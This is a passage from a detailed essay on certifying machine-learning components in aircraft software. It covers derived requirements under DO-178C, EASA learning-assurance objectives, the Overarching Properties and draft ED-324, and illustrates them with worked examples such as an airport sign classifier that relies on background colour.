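However, the word "directly" limits the objection to identifying derived requirements from the weights. A tester may still find a particular behaviour by varying the images and watching the outputs, without knowing which weights produce it.

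### A specification to validate

Software engineers distinguish verification, which checks a product against its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification describes what people need. Christian Kästner, a software engineering researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in his 2020 essay *Machine Learning is Requirements Engineering* that training belongs on the validation side. On his account, training produces a proposed specification from examples rather than implementing an existing one. Developers should therefore ask whether the model suits its purpose, because they have no earlier specification to check it against.

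Suppose the classifier mistakes a faded holding-position sign for a direction sign. The code has multiplied the right numbers in the right order, and a tester who compares it with the trained network finds no discrepancy, so the mistake is in what the network specifies.

Kästner's argument suits derived requirements, which need validation because there is no parent requirement to show whether they are right. It only partly fits the sign classifier. Every sign has a true class, and the textual requirements state how often the network must identify it, so testers can verify a good deal in the ordinary way. The text doesn't specify how the network tells signs apart or what it does when conditions drift away from those in the training images. Kästner's argument applies to these unspecified behaviours, which DO-178C's definition would also count as derived.

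### What EASA asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, or EASA, addresses derived requirements for machine learning explicitly. The passage comes just before the data-management section in the second issue of its concept paper, published in March 2024, which covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. EASA observes that managing data, training a model and implementing it all produce requirements that may not trace to higher-level ones. It calls these derived requirements and sets two objectives for them:

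- **DA-08:** the applicant should document evidence that all derived requirements from these processes have gone to the system processes, including the safety assessment.
- **DA-09:** the applicant should document evidence that it has validated the derived requirements and determined any effect on the safety assessment and the system requirements.

In a note, EASA adds that reviewers should identify the function each derived requirement supports so that they can assign the right class of failure condition. This follows the DO-178C procedure but makes validation explicit. It was also new, as Dmitriev and colleagues found no matching objective for derived requirements when they compared their level C work with EASA's 2023 text.

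EASA also lists the sources of derived requirements: the parameters of the operational design domain, data quality, data preprocessing, and several objectives for training and implementation. For example, a derived requirement could be that the images include blur from a vibrating camera. Such requirements state what developers decide about the training. EASA's list does not mention behaviours that the trained model turns out to have.

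The concept paper does offer an indirect way for learned behaviours to become derived requirements. EASA lets developers make the operational design domain of a machine-learning component narrower than the conditions in which the whole system operates, so that it covers only conditions where the model performs as required. If the sign classifier did badly in fog, its developers could exclude fog. That exclusion would be a new limit with no parent requirement, and under DA-08 it would go to the safety assessors. A weakness that emerged in training would then have become a derived requirement, but only as a limit on conditions, and the assessors might never learn what the network does in fog.

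None of this is binding yet. EASA describes the second issue as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance. The formal rules are to come through Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which EASA published on 10 November 2025. EASA's summary of the proposal describes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, and does not mention derived requirements. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the proposal's requirements as not tied to any particular technology and lists transparency and human oversight among the challenges they address.

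EASA opened the proposal to consultation for three months, and AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second notice would follow in 2026. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) still described NPA 2025-07 as a proposal and did not say it had been adopted.

EASA is also replacing the concept paper, the non-binding guidance that DA-08 and DA-09 come from. In June 2026 it released a proposed third issue (EASA, 2026), which adds advanced automation and further techniques such as reinforcement learning, and it took comments until 12 August.

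### A classifier that relies on colour

An invented example can show how the procedure might work for a behaviour of the model itself. It starts from the classifier's published requirements, under which the network must detect two kinds of airport sign and report which is which. Mandatory signs, such as those at holding positions, have a red background, and information signs have a yellow one. The requirements mention these colours to identify the signs, but the network doesn't have to tell the signs apart by colour, much less by colour alone.

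Suppose a tester takes 1,000 images of mandatory signs and digitally repaints the backgrounds yellow, leaving the shape and lettering as they were. The network now reports 970 of the signs as information signs. The tester then changes the colour in small steps and measures the ratio of green to red in the background:

$$q = \frac{\text{mean green value}}{\text{mean red value}}$$

A new red sign has a $q$ of about 0.2 and a new yellow one about 0.8. The network's answer usually switches near 0.5.

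The team could write this as "the classifier shall report a detected sign as mandatory if $q$ is below 0.5 and as information otherwise, whatever its lettering". As with the filter, people outside the software team would need a plainer version, perhaps "the classifier may report a mandatory sign as an information sign if its background looks more yellow than red". Unlike the filter, which always matches its formula, the classifier's output differed from the first version on 30 of the repainted signs, so the team also has to record that exception rate.

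There are good reasons to accept the network's use of colour. Airport standards assign these colours to these signs, so colour is a legitimate cue. It is also a practical one, because a sign in the network's input may be only 10 pixels high, which leaves very few pixels for each letter. But these reasons do not explain how the behaviour arose. The network learned to use colour because colour separated the training images, and nobody compared it with lettering and chose it. The engineer who designed the filter could tell an assessor which alternatives were considered and why they were rejected, but there is no such history for the network's use of colour.

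The requirement then goes to the safety assessment. The assessors know that red paint fades and that cameras sometimes misjudge colour in low sunlight. Suppose a faded sign has a $q$ of 0.45, and at dusk the camera's colour correction raises green relative to red by 20 per cent:

$$0.45 \times 1.2 = 0.54$$

The network now reports a holding-position sign as an information sign. How much that matters depends on the use.

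| Use of the classifier | Effect of the mistake | A possible decision |
|---|---|---|
| Announces signs to the pilots (level D) | The pilots get a misleading announcement but can see the sign | Accept the behaviour and tell pilots about it |
| Triggers a warning or automatic braking (level C) | No warning comes before the holding position | Require correct answers for faded signs, and retrain |
| Guides an aircraft that taxis itself (level A or B) | The aircraft may enter a runway without clearance | Reject any design in which colour alone decides the class |

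The assessors' decision determines the tests. If they accept the behaviour, testers keep the graded images and check that the answer still switches near a $q$ of 0.5 after any change to the software. If they ask for better handling of faded signs, they might add a parent requirement that the classifier recognise mandatory signs up to a $q$ of 0.7. A network that passed the old test would violate this requirement, so testers would replace the test with images of faded signs with $q$ between 0.5 and 0.7, and expect the answer "mandatory" each time.

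The effects of meeting the new requirement are harder to predict than they were for the filter. An engineer can calculate the effects of shortening the average from ten samples to four, but retraining on faded signs can change every weight in the network. The network may rely less on colour but start to depend on something else instead, so the testers would have to repeat their search as well as their tests.

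The finding also matters for the two-network design for level C. Both networks learned from flight simulators, and if both simulators show signs in fresh standard colours, both networks may have learned to rely on colour. A faded sign could then mislead them in the same way. The monitor would receive two matching classes and two overlapping boxes, and pass on the wrong answer. The study's eight architectural requirements cover differences in design, data, hardware and staff, but do not mention the features the networks rely on.

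An assessor who had read the colour requirement could ask for one of the networks to work from greyscale images. The two networks would then probably disagree about the faded sign, and the monitor would mark the output as invalid. The position is most persuasive here because the architecture was supposed to make up for the missing derived requirements, and recording just one behaviour would have exposed a possible weakness in it.

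### One requirement or many

The colour example concerns one behaviour, whereas Dmitriev and colleagues treat the whole network as requirements. These two versions of the position produce different results.

A complete weight file, together with the network's structure, is in some ways an excellent requirement, because it permits only one interpretation and testers can compare the finished code with it image by image. But an assessor could not tell from the file what the network would do with a faded sign without running it, and the only reason the team could give for the requirement would be that training produced these numbers. Dmitriev and colleagues accept that people cannot review such a network for accuracy or consistency by reading it. The file counts as written down, but the rest of the procedure cannot be applied to it. At level D this causes no trouble because the standard doesn't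 require anyone to review the file.

Individual behaviours can have reasons, and assessors can respond to them, but they cannot replace the weight file. A programmer given only the colour requirement would write a few lines of code that compare green with red, not the network. So the colour requirement isn't a low-level requirement in DO-178C's sense. It belongs above the weights, as an additional high-level requirement. Derived high-level requirements go to the safety assessment even at level D, so the assessors would learn about the reliance on colour even in the version that only informs pilots. Dmitriev and colleagues' workflow, by contrast, would have left that reliance inside the network.

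Weights also seem to fit another DO-178C category, *parameter data items*, which are files, such as configuration tables, that change what software does without changing its executable code. Dmitriev and colleagues rejected this category because the standard requires verification of all the behaviour that results from a parameter file, which is practical for a short table but, in their view, impossible for a large network.

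This choice of category decides whether the network can comply. The objective that a parameter file be correct and complete applies at level D, but the objectives for low-level requirements don't. The same weights would therefore fail if classed as parameter data but pass if classed as low-level requirements, even though nobody would know any more about them. A sceptic could fairly say that Dmitriev and colleagues chose the category that is easiest to satisfy.

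The case for treating a trained model as derived requirements rests on a precedent in DO-331, under which aircraft makers already accept diagrams full of tuned numbers as low-level requirements. But an engineer can usually explain what would happen if a gain in a control diagram were larger, and nobody can do that for a single weight in the sign classifier. The precedent therefore gives more support for calling the model a set of requirements than for assuming it can be reviewed as requirements normally are.

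## The case that unspecified behaviour is a defect until shown harmless

Suppose the sign-classifier team keeps the colour requirement, under which the answer switches from mandatory to information at $q$ = 0.5, where $q$ is the ratio of green to red. At dusk, the faded holding-position sign reaches 0.54, and the network classifies it as an information sign, which is wrong but meets the requirement. Later the team trains a better network that reads the lettering and classifies the faded sign correctly, and this network fails the test because its answer violates the colour requirement.

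The opposing view starts from cases like this. It holds that nobody asked for the behaviours that training adds, so developers should treat each one as a possible fault until someone shows it does no harm. As with the case for derived requirements, nobody has made this argument in full. Its parts come from a set of approval principles called the Overarching Properties, an engineer at the aircraft supplier Collins Aerospace, and an older dispute about requirements that developers write after the code.

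### Prescribing and describing

The same words can state a requirement or a description. When a system doesn't match a requirement, the system is wrong and someone has to fix it, whereas a mismatch with a description means someone has to correct the description.

The engineer who designed the angle-of-attack filter prescribed an average of ten samples, so code that averages only nine is wrong, even though the delay is shorter. The tester who repainted the airport signs was describing what the network did. Nothing about airports or paint made 0.5 the right value of $q$, so if the network's answer had switched at 0.6, the tester would have written 0.6.

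Cofer's slides *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describe an example from a neural network that steers an aircraft away from collisions. Analysts used Marabou, a program that checks mathematically whether a network has a given property, to confirm that the aircraft always turns away from another one flying in the same direction when the two are less than 2,750 metres apart. They also found that it does not turn away from an incoming aircraft at the minimum distance. This second behaviour has the form of a requirement, because it is precise and repeatable and a tester could check it in every later version. But Cofer lists it as unintended, and nobody would want later versions to preserve it.

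A supporter of derived requirements can rightly answer that the procedure would stop this one, because any safety assessor would reject it, but that answer is weaker for behaviours that look reasonable. An engineer asked to justify the reliance on colour could easily give a good reason, even though nobody chose the behaviour for that reason. Once a reviewer accepts it, later engineers may read the 0.5 as something the aircraft needs.

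On the opposing view, a learned behaviour is more like extraneous code, which developers must remove, than a derived requirement, because nobody chose it. The comparison is imperfect because developers can't delete an image classifier's reliance on colour the way a programmer can delete a forgotten debugging instruction. They can only retrain the classifier and test it again. The classifier also has to rely on some features of the image, and its developers used machine learning because they couldn't specify which ones. If every unspecified behaviour were a defect, every trained network would be defective, so the view is workable only if developers may keep the behaviours they can show to be harmless.

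Cofer asks developers to show that training has introduced no unintended behaviour, by which he means bad answers to inputs between the training examples, large changes in output after small disturbances, and failures near the edge of the operational design domain. He calls DO-178C's traceability objectives irrelevant to trained networks. He thinks developers can justify the absence of unintended behaviour in small networks with a few well-defined sensor inputs, even at level A, through formal methods, other mathematical reasoning or extremely dense testing. Complex networks, such as those that work from images, can't yet meet that standard. At level D he would treat the software as a black box and not ask developers to show anything about unintended functions.

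By that standard, the sign classifier could inform pilots but not guide an aircraft that taxis itself, no matter how many of its behaviours the team had written down.

### Requirements written after the code

Regulators faced a similar problem before neural networks. Some developers had working code, often bought off the shelf or left over from an earlier project, but no requirements for it. They proposed to write the requirements from the code, a practice called reverse engineering. DO-178B allowed developers to regenerate missing documents this way, but in June 2003 the Certification Authorities Software Team (CAST), a group of regulators' software specialists, issued a position paper on its concerns about the practice.

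A later FAA-sponsored study of reverse engineering, *Reverse Engineering for Software and Digital Systems* (Romanski, DeWalt and Daniels, 2016), explains that applicants worked in different ways and had no common terminology, so authorities had to judge every proposal separately. Its survey drew 162 responses about software. Among respondents who approve software, 18 per cent said they rejected any project that used reverse engineering. Developers, however, reported that authorities initially rejected fewer than 5 per cent of such projects and eventually approved almost all of them.

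Romanski and colleagues explain that each step in ordinary development starts from something engineers assume to be correct. If the code doesn't match the requirement, they change the code. In reverse engineering, engineers may know little or nothing about whether the code is correct. A requirement written from the code can describe it accurately without establishing that the function is complete, correct or wanted. The study wasn't about neural networks, but the same reasoning applies if a tester writes requirements from a network's outputs.

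A requirement that merely restates the code also weakens the tests based on it. Those tests exercise what the programmer wrote, so they are much less able to detect wrong, missing or unintended functions. A test that the classifier still switches at 0.5 has the same flaw, because it can detect only a change.

The study nevertheless defends reverse engineering under certain conditions. Requirements must not be a line-by-line paraphrase of the code, which anyone can write without understanding what the code is for. A subject matter expert, who knows what the finished product should do, must judge whether the behaviour is acceptable. New derived requirements go to the safety assessment as usual.

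These conditions answer part of the objection, because an accepted reason can supply the missing intention. Suppose an expert on airport operations learns that the classifier relies on colour and decides that a red background should determine the classification, even when the lettering is unreadable. That decision is a prescription, although it came after the training. It would probably not contain the number 0.5. The expert would base the limit on how far the paint on real signs fades before an airport replaces it, and the present network might fail that limit.

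DO-178C already lets developers correct a requirement in this way, based on a test result. The filter's requirement for invalid samples was also written after the code, but it set a limit that the code lacked, so the programmer had to change the code. Such a requirement is sound because somebody decided what the software should do on grounds other than what it already did.

There is also evidence that writing requirements after the code can expose faults. Romanski and colleagues examined 13 projects, with about 250,000 lines of code, that Romanski's company, Verocel, had reverse-engineered. The projects' databases held 2,064 reports of the two most serious kinds of problem. Engineers found 54 per cent of them by manual analysis, typically while writing requirements from the code. All the automated methods together, including functional tests and coverage analysis, found 23 per cent.

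An engineer reading a function that receives the address of a stored value expects the function to check that the address is valid before using it. If the check is missing, the engineer writes the requirement anyway and reports the code as faulty. The requirement is written after the code but doesn't copy it, because the engineer has an independent idea of what such a function should do.

Verocel sells this kind of work, and the study had no comparison group that wrote requirements first for the same software, so the figures don't establish that late requirements are as good as early ones. But they make it hard to argue that late requirements only approve what the code already does. Less of the benefit would carry over to a neural network, because Verocel's engineers could read a function and work out its purpose, whereas an expert on airport signs can only compare the network's outputs with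 expectations. The expert would object to a network that ignores lettering, but might have no expectation about how sharp a sign's edges should be.

The study's system for grading errors also suggests that a team could record a learned behaviour in a problem report rather than as a requirement. Its example is a square-root function that returns a wrong value for negative numbers. If analysis shows that the rest of the program only supplies positive numbers, the function can stay as it is. The team records the error and the justification in a problem report and recommends a correction, but does not write a requirement for the function to return wrong values.

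The reliance on colour could go into a problem report too. The safety assessors would receive the same information and could reach the same decision. But if the next network read the lettering, it would resolve the problem report instead of failing a test. A problem report therefore seems the better record for behaviours that a team tolerates but doesn't want.

### Intent, correctness and innocuity

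The Overarching Properties are meant to describe, in general terms, what a product must be like to be approved for use on an aircraft. Work on them began at an FAA workshop in 2015. The defining text is Holloway's *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (2019), which is not official guidance. The properties offer another route to approval alongside standards such as DO-178C, and they appeal to people working on machine learning because they don't prescribe levels of requirements or kinds of test.

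The text avoids the word "requirement", since engineers tend to read their own meaning into it. *Desired behaviour* means the needs and constraints that stakeholders express, including those that come from the safety assessment and from regulations. *Defined intended behaviour* is the record of the desired behaviour, which will often be a set of requirements. The *implementation* is whatever the applicant submits for approval. There are three properties:

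- **Intent:** the defined intended behaviour captures everything in the desired behaviour, and captures it accurately.
- **Correctness:** under foreseeable operating conditions, which include all known normal and abnormal ones, the implementation is correct with respect to that record.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the implementation that the record does not require "has no unacceptable impact", which means that it does not compromise the safety assessment.

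A simplified version in symbols makes the relation between them easier to follow. Let $D$ be the set of behaviours that stakeholders want, $R$ the set that the record requires, and $B$ the set that the product actually has. Then

$$\text{Intent: } R = D \qquad \text{Correctness: } R \subseteq B \qquad \text{Innocuity: every } b \in B \setminus R \text{ is harmless}$$

where $B \setminus R$ means the behaviours that the product has but the record does not require. The filter's steady output belongs to $R$. Its 90 ms delay belongs to $B \setminus R$ until someone writes it down.

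Innocuity puts the burden of proof on the applicant, so a regulator doesn't have to prove that an unrequired behaviour is dangerous. The product lacks the property until the applicant shows that the behaviour is harmless. Holloway gives two reasons for allowing unrequired parts. Developers often reuse an item and need only some of its functions, and derived requirements need extra assurance that they introduce no safety problem. He expects developers to include derived requirements in the desired behaviour as well, and to send them to the safety assessors.

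A team could also abuse a record of learned behaviours, because writing a behaviour down as a requirement moves it from $B \setminus R$ into $R$. If the team could discover everything its network does and require all of it, then $R = B$. The product would be correct by definition, and no behaviour would be left to assess for innocuity. Intent would be the only remaining check, because it is met only if stakeholders want everything in the record.

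Whether this safeguard is enough depends on the stakeholders. If they learn that the classifier relies on colour, consider faded signs and accept the behaviour for good reasons, then $D$ has grown and the record accurately reflects their judgement. But $D$ would formally grow in the same way if they signed a list of 300 behaviours without reading it. The Overarching Properties assume that stakeholders know enough to express what they want, and applicants don't have to justify that assumption.

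Holloway also acknowledges that nobody has conclusively shown that the three properties are sufficient for safety. He had challenged doubters to describe a product that has all three but should not fly, and by 2019 nobody had done so. Daw and Holloway's *From Skepticism to Understanding* presents the properties as a new expression of old principles, including the principle that a product should do nothing it is not supposed to do. Innocuity is more lenient because it allows harmless extras.

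Daw and Holloway also list trials of the properties on AI systems. In one, a neural network monitors the health of a battery in an aircraft's power supply. The analysts could not fully demonstrate intent or correctness because they could not show that the data were representative, but they did establish innocuity. So analysts can sometimes argue that a network will do no harm without showing that it does its job, presumably because harm depends on what the surrounding system does with the output.

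### A network that steers an aircraft after landing

In July 2026, the FAA published a harder test of the properties by engineers at GE, whose conclusions are not FAA policy. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) applies the properties to a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway's centreline after touchdown. A neural network uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle at which it is pointing. The flight management system converts these estimates into steering commands. The software is at level A because a failure could be catastrophic.

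The network is small and already existed. Its developers trained it on 179,327 flight simulator images of one runway, taken in the morning, in the afternoon, at night and under overcast skies. Each image is reduced to a grid of 8 by 16 grey values, each the average of the 16 brightest pixels in one part of the picture. On test images, the network's mean squared error was between 2.7 and 3.7 in the three daytime conditions and 15.7 at night.

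That weakness at night is a measurable learned behaviour and a good test of the two views. "The network shall be less accurate at night" would be an absurd requirement. A team could forbid night landings, add night images or find another way to catch the errors, any of which would be a real prescription.

Innocuity gave Paul and colleagues trouble because it concerns "parts" of the implementation, and nobody can reliably divide a network into parts and trace them to requirements. They replaced parts with failure conditions. Their argument runs as follows:

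1. A safety assessment of the network and its input filter identifies every behaviour that could contribute to an unacceptable impact.
2. Developers mitigate each of these behaviours, through requirements either on the network and its filter or on the equipment that receives the output.
3. Therefore no part of the component can lead to an unacceptable impact, since any part that could would already have appeared in the assessment.

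Paul and colleagues count a network's wrong answer as a failure condition if it can contribute to a failure of the aircraft. This applies even to a wrong answer on an ordinary image the network never trained on, which is acceptable by the standards of machine learning because no such network is right every time. Their definition comes close to treating unspecified behaviour as a defect until shown harmless.

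They then dealt with one of these failures through a requirement that they labelled as derived. The assessment had found that the network might go wrong when noise, tilt or stretching altered an image slightly, so they required the training data to include altered images that exercise all known non-adversarial variations in the input that can affect the output. This requirement prescribes what the developers must do about a behaviour rather than describing the behaviour, so a set of training data can violate it. Both sides of the argument could accept this kind of derived requirement, although Paul and colleagues leave open whether their example is a good one.

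No requirement on the training data can cover every image, and the network can't detect when its answer to an unfamiliar image is wrong. The design therefore uses three cameras, each with its own network, and requires the flight management system to announce that it can't determine the aircraft's position if the values from all three networks disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

This protection doesn't require anyone to know which learned behaviour caused an error. But like the sign classifier's two-network design, it fails if the networks share an error. Suppose all three learned to treat the brightest lengthwise line as the centreline, as it was on the runway in the training images. On another runway, a strip of pale concrete runs parallel to the centreline and two metres to its left. When the aircraft is on the centreline, all three networks put it two metres too far right. Because they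 agree, the system gives no warning and steers the aircraft left.

The argument for innocuity would cover this case only if the assessors had thought of it in step 1. Paul and colleagues concede that for such systems it is hard to prove that an assessment has found every failure condition, and they say the ones they list are examples. They also leave several questions open, including how to test whether a dataset is representative and how to detect a network's failures during operation. Supporters of derived requirements can fairly reply that innocuity doesn't free anyone from searching for learned behaviours. An assessor can't judge a behaviour harmless, or add a safeguard designed for it, before someone has found or at least imagined it.

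### An unfamiliar green light

*ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) describes ADIMA, a working prototype whose developers met the same difficulty. ADIMA identifies the devices plugged into an aircraft's computer modules. It passes a series of currents through a device, measures the voltages and compares the resulting curve with what it learned from LEDs of four colours. The same approach could serve cabin lighting at level D and emergency lighting at level A.

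ADIMA contains two networks. An *autoencoder*, trained to compress its input and then reconstruct it, first checks whether the device resembles anything in the training data. A classifier then identifies the colour of the LED. If the autoencoder's reconstruction is poor, the device is probably unfamiliar, and ADIMA doesn't use the classifier's answer.

The classifier made no mistakes on the training and validation data, which came from 20 LEDs of each colour. The developers then tested it on motors and empty ports. It was wrong every time because it could only answer with a colour, and it was usually 100 per cent confident. In the safety assessment, this is the worst kind of error, because driving a motor as if it were a lamp could start a fire. The autoencoder solved this problem. Its typical reconstruction error was about 0.00006 for an intact LED, 0.1 for an unknown device and 10 for an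 empty port, so a threshold could easily separate them.

This is how innocuity is meant to work. Nobody required the classifier to label motors as LEDs, and nobody could remove that behaviour from the weights, but the developers made it harmless by placing a check in front of the classifier.

Luettig and colleagues wrote out their argument for each property and marked its *defeaters*, the doubts that would undermine it if left unanswered. For innocuity, they listed possible causes of unintended behaviour, including instability, unfamiliar data, data that drift over time and gaps in the operational design domain. The defeater was that they could not tell whether the list was complete. They also knew of no guidelines for deciding which other devices someone might plug in.

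Their own tests produced an example while they were checking the effect of temperature. The data included a different type of green LED, whose electrical curve resembled that of a blue one. The classifier labelled it blue, and the autoencoder did not flag it because the curve was normal for a blue LED. The safety assessment rates a wrong colour as an inconvenience with no safety effect. But if a device other than an LED had a similar curve, it would pass the same check, and the assessment rates the use of such a device as catastrophic.

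This behaviour is easy to describe once found. ADIMA treats anything with the curve of a blue LED as a blue LED. No one should turn that description into a requirement, but a safety assessor who read it could immediately ask which other devices have such a curve.

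## The case for limits on performance in place of a record of behaviours

However much they tested, ADIMA's developers could not have been sure that they had found every device with a misleading curve. One response is to stop trying to list what a model has learned. Developers would instead control the data it learns from, measure how often it is wrong, state the conditions in which it may operate, and design the rest of the system to cope with errors at that rate.

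This position is closer to official policy than the other two. Its main premise, that safety in machine learning is "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance", appears in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides on a draft standard. But the claim that limits on performance could replace a record of behaviours goes further than any regulator or standards body does. None of them argues that developers should avoid recording behaviours, and EASA, whose guidance supplies much of the procedure, also has objectives for derived requirements.

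An error rate has a great advantage over a list of behaviours because it includes errors nobody understands. A team that has never thought about sharp edges will still count more missed signs if its test images include enough weathered ones.

### Learning assurance

EASA calls its procedure *learning assurance*, meaning planned, systematic work to show, with enough confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The resulting model must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance and cope with new data and disturbances. EASA still expects ordinary requirements for the system as a whole, but it accepts that the levels of design that come from training need a different method.

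Engineers often draw ordinary development as a V. Requirements and design become more detailed down the left side, and tests of larger and larger assemblies go up the right. EASA adds a second V for the learning, which makes a W. For the airport sign classifier, the work would go roughly like this:

1. The team writes requirements for the *machine-learning constituent*, which is the network together with the processing of its inputs and outputs. It also defines the constituent's operational design domain.
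2. The team sets requirements for the data, such as the origin of each image, the accuracy of the labels and how well the images represent the domain. It then assembles separate sets of images for training, for comparing candidate networks and for the final test.
3. The team trains the network and measures its performance on images it did not learn from. This is the middle peak of the W.
4. Programmers turn the trained network into software for the aircraft's computer, and the team shows that the conversion has not made it worse.
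5. Testers check the installed constituent against the requirements from step 1.

Step 4 is there because developers train networks on powerful machines with tools that may not suit an aircraft. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer warn in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that moving a network to a smaller computer can introduce subtle discrepancies. They work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, which have to satisfy these rules.

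In step 3, EASA also wants a number for how much worse the network may do on new data than on the data it learned from. This is one of the harder objectives, and EASA admits that there are no accepted ways yet to meet some of them for the most critical uses. It will therefore begin with level C and below for supervised learning, which uses labelled data, and with level D for unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data.

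EASA also rules out lowering the assurance level of individual items inside a constituent. This could be a problem for the sign classifier's design, which reaches level C with two networks that each need only level D. The design would probably depend on EASA accepting the networks as separate constituents.

*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that public comments on EASA's first proposed AI rules had closed in March and that the agency still had to respond to them. EASA will extend the framework to generative AI, which includes language models, at a later date, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*.

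### A joint standard, still in draft

EASA and the FAA both accept DO-178C, so a developer can follow one standard in Europe and the United States. ED-324 is meant to provide a similarly shared standard for machine learning. EUROCAE and SAE International are writing it together, and SAE's number for it is ARP6983. It would add a layer between the guidelines for whole systems and DO-178C, which would still govern the code.

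The first issue of the standard covers only models that are trained by supervised learning and stay fixed in use, in aircraft and air traffic management, up to level C. Developers can't use it if the hazard assessment calls for a higher level. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which includes regulators, could not agree on guidance for levels A and B.

Neither the slides nor Bezzecchi and colleagues' description of the draft mentions derived requirements. In both accounts, requirements flow down from the system to the constituent and then to the data and the model. The final text may well cover derived requirements, since it has to connect with ARP4754B and DO-178C, which both cover them.

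In the draft, SAE International and EUROCAE treat a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. A qualified model may still have open problem reports, where a team could presumably record known bad behaviour such as the sign classifier's reliance on colour.

Publication of ED-324 has been delayed. In August 2025, EUROCAE and SAE were aiming for June 2026 and were still working through about 1,800 comments from SAE's first ballot. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025*, published in mid-2026, listed ED-324 as under development. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* working group page still listed it as a draft, with a target of 31 December. The companion document on use cases has a target of June 2027.

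### What the FAA would measure

The FAA has a more basic reservation about ED-324, which is that the draft concentrates on how developers work and says too little about the finished model. In meetings with industry, the agency has described six characteristics of a trained model. Applicants would write requirements for each one and show that the deployed system meets them. Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise them as follows:

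| Characteristic | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the outputs match the expected outputs in the modelling data |
| Behaviour | The model's outputs, which are "intended" for inputs inside the operational design domain and "unintended" for inputs outside it |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of error when the model makes predictions |
| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the model's calculation is |
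| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when something disturbs the input |
| Data completeness | Whether the modelling data cover the range of valid inputs |

The definition of behaviour is odd because it counts even a wrong answer as intended if the input lies inside the domain. Suppose the sign classifier's domain includes dusk and old paint, and at dusk the classifier mistakes a faded holding-position sign for an information sign. That mistake counts as intended behaviour, although nobody intended it. If the team then narrows the domain to exclude dusk, the same answer to the same image becomes unintended, even though the network has not changed. Cofer's own slides use the word more broadly, to include bad answers between the training examples.

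The definition is useful in practice because developers can often build a check that rejects inputs from outside the domain, as ADIMA's autoencoder rejected motors and empty ports, and it helps to have a name for what the check rejects. The FAA also counts errors inside the domain towards the expected error, but it doesn't name them separately. The faded sign is therefore counted as one wrong answer among thousands of right ones, and the label that might have prompted someone to ask about its cause applies only to inputs outside the domain.

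A sensitivity test might expose the cause. A tester who raised the green in every image by 20 per cent would find that the model classified some mandatory signs differently. But the tester would have to choose to vary colour, and one who added random noise or blur instead might find nothing.

### A network that suggests a cruising altitude

Limits on performance have already supported one agreement with the FAA. Collins Aerospace developed a function called Recommended Cruise Level, which suggests good altitudes to pilots. An ordinary algorithm could do the job but needs a lot of computation, so Collins used a small neural network instead. Collins and the FAA chose a function at level D because the pilots decide whether to follow the suggestion.

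Collins began with a paper on the network's design and operational design domain, the training data and process, and the test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed how such evidence could satisfy the existing rules, and the FAA recorded the agreement in an approved Issue Paper, the document it uses to settle novel questions in a particular project. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom is a Collins engineer, the usual assurance applied in full to the network, even though it was only part of a larger piece of software.

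This case is nearly ideal for setting limits on performance. If the older algorithm gives the right answer for any weight, temperature and wind, developers can generate as many test cases as they like and compare the network's answers with the algorithm's. The inputs are presumably a short list of numbers, so testers can cover the range of possible values densely. A simple check could also reject any suggestion above the aircraft's maximum altitude, whatever the network had learned. A list of the network's learned behaviours would probably add little.

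*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year project, considers a stronger form of protection called run-time assurance, in which a simpler system monitors the network during operation and can take over. This works best when the simpler system can detect a bad output. Checking a maximum altitude is easy, but to detect reliably when the sign classifier had missed a sign, the simpler system would need its own source of information, such as an airport map.

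### From a safety objective to an error rate

The Collins function does not specify how a team should choose the limit. A team could choose 95 per cent accuracy because it sounds good, without basing the figure on a hazard. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) proposes a way to calculate the limit from the safety assessment.

Aviation already sets numerical limits on how often a failure condition may occur, but engineers have traditionally passed those numbers down only to hardware. DO-178C avoids failure probabilities for software. A frozen network is deterministic, and a given image always produces the same answer. Pai argues that it can still have a failure probability, because the images arrive in a way that nobody can predict exactly. If $f(x)$ is the network's answer to image $x$ and $y$ is the correct answer, then

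$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \sum_{x:\, f(x)\neq y} \Pr(x)$$

The sum adds up the probabilities of all the images that the network gets wrong.

Pai's example comes from a 2024 safety assessment by Dmitriev and colleagues. An aircraft system uses a camera and a neural network to detect no-entry signs during taxiing, and it alerts the crew if the aircraft approaches one. The calculation has four steps.

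1. A malfunction of the alert is a minor failure condition, because the pilots are watching for signs themselves. The permitted rate is 1 in 1,000 flight hours.
2. A fault tree, which is a diagram of the combinations of failures that could cause the malfunction, divides this allowance among the parts. The sign detector may fail to confirm a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations.
3. The detector doesn't depend on a single image. It examines 12 in a row and confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six. It therefore fails when the network misses the sign in seven or more.
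4. If $p$ is the chance of a miss in one image, and misses are independent, the chance of a failure is

$$\Pr(\text{no confirmation}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i}\, p^{i} (1-p)^{12-i}$$

Setting this equal to 0.0002 gives a $p$ of about 0.124. Pai chooses 0.1 to leave a margin, and at that value the formula gives about 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000. So a network that misses the sign in one image out of ten is good enough for this use, mostly because of the rule about six images.

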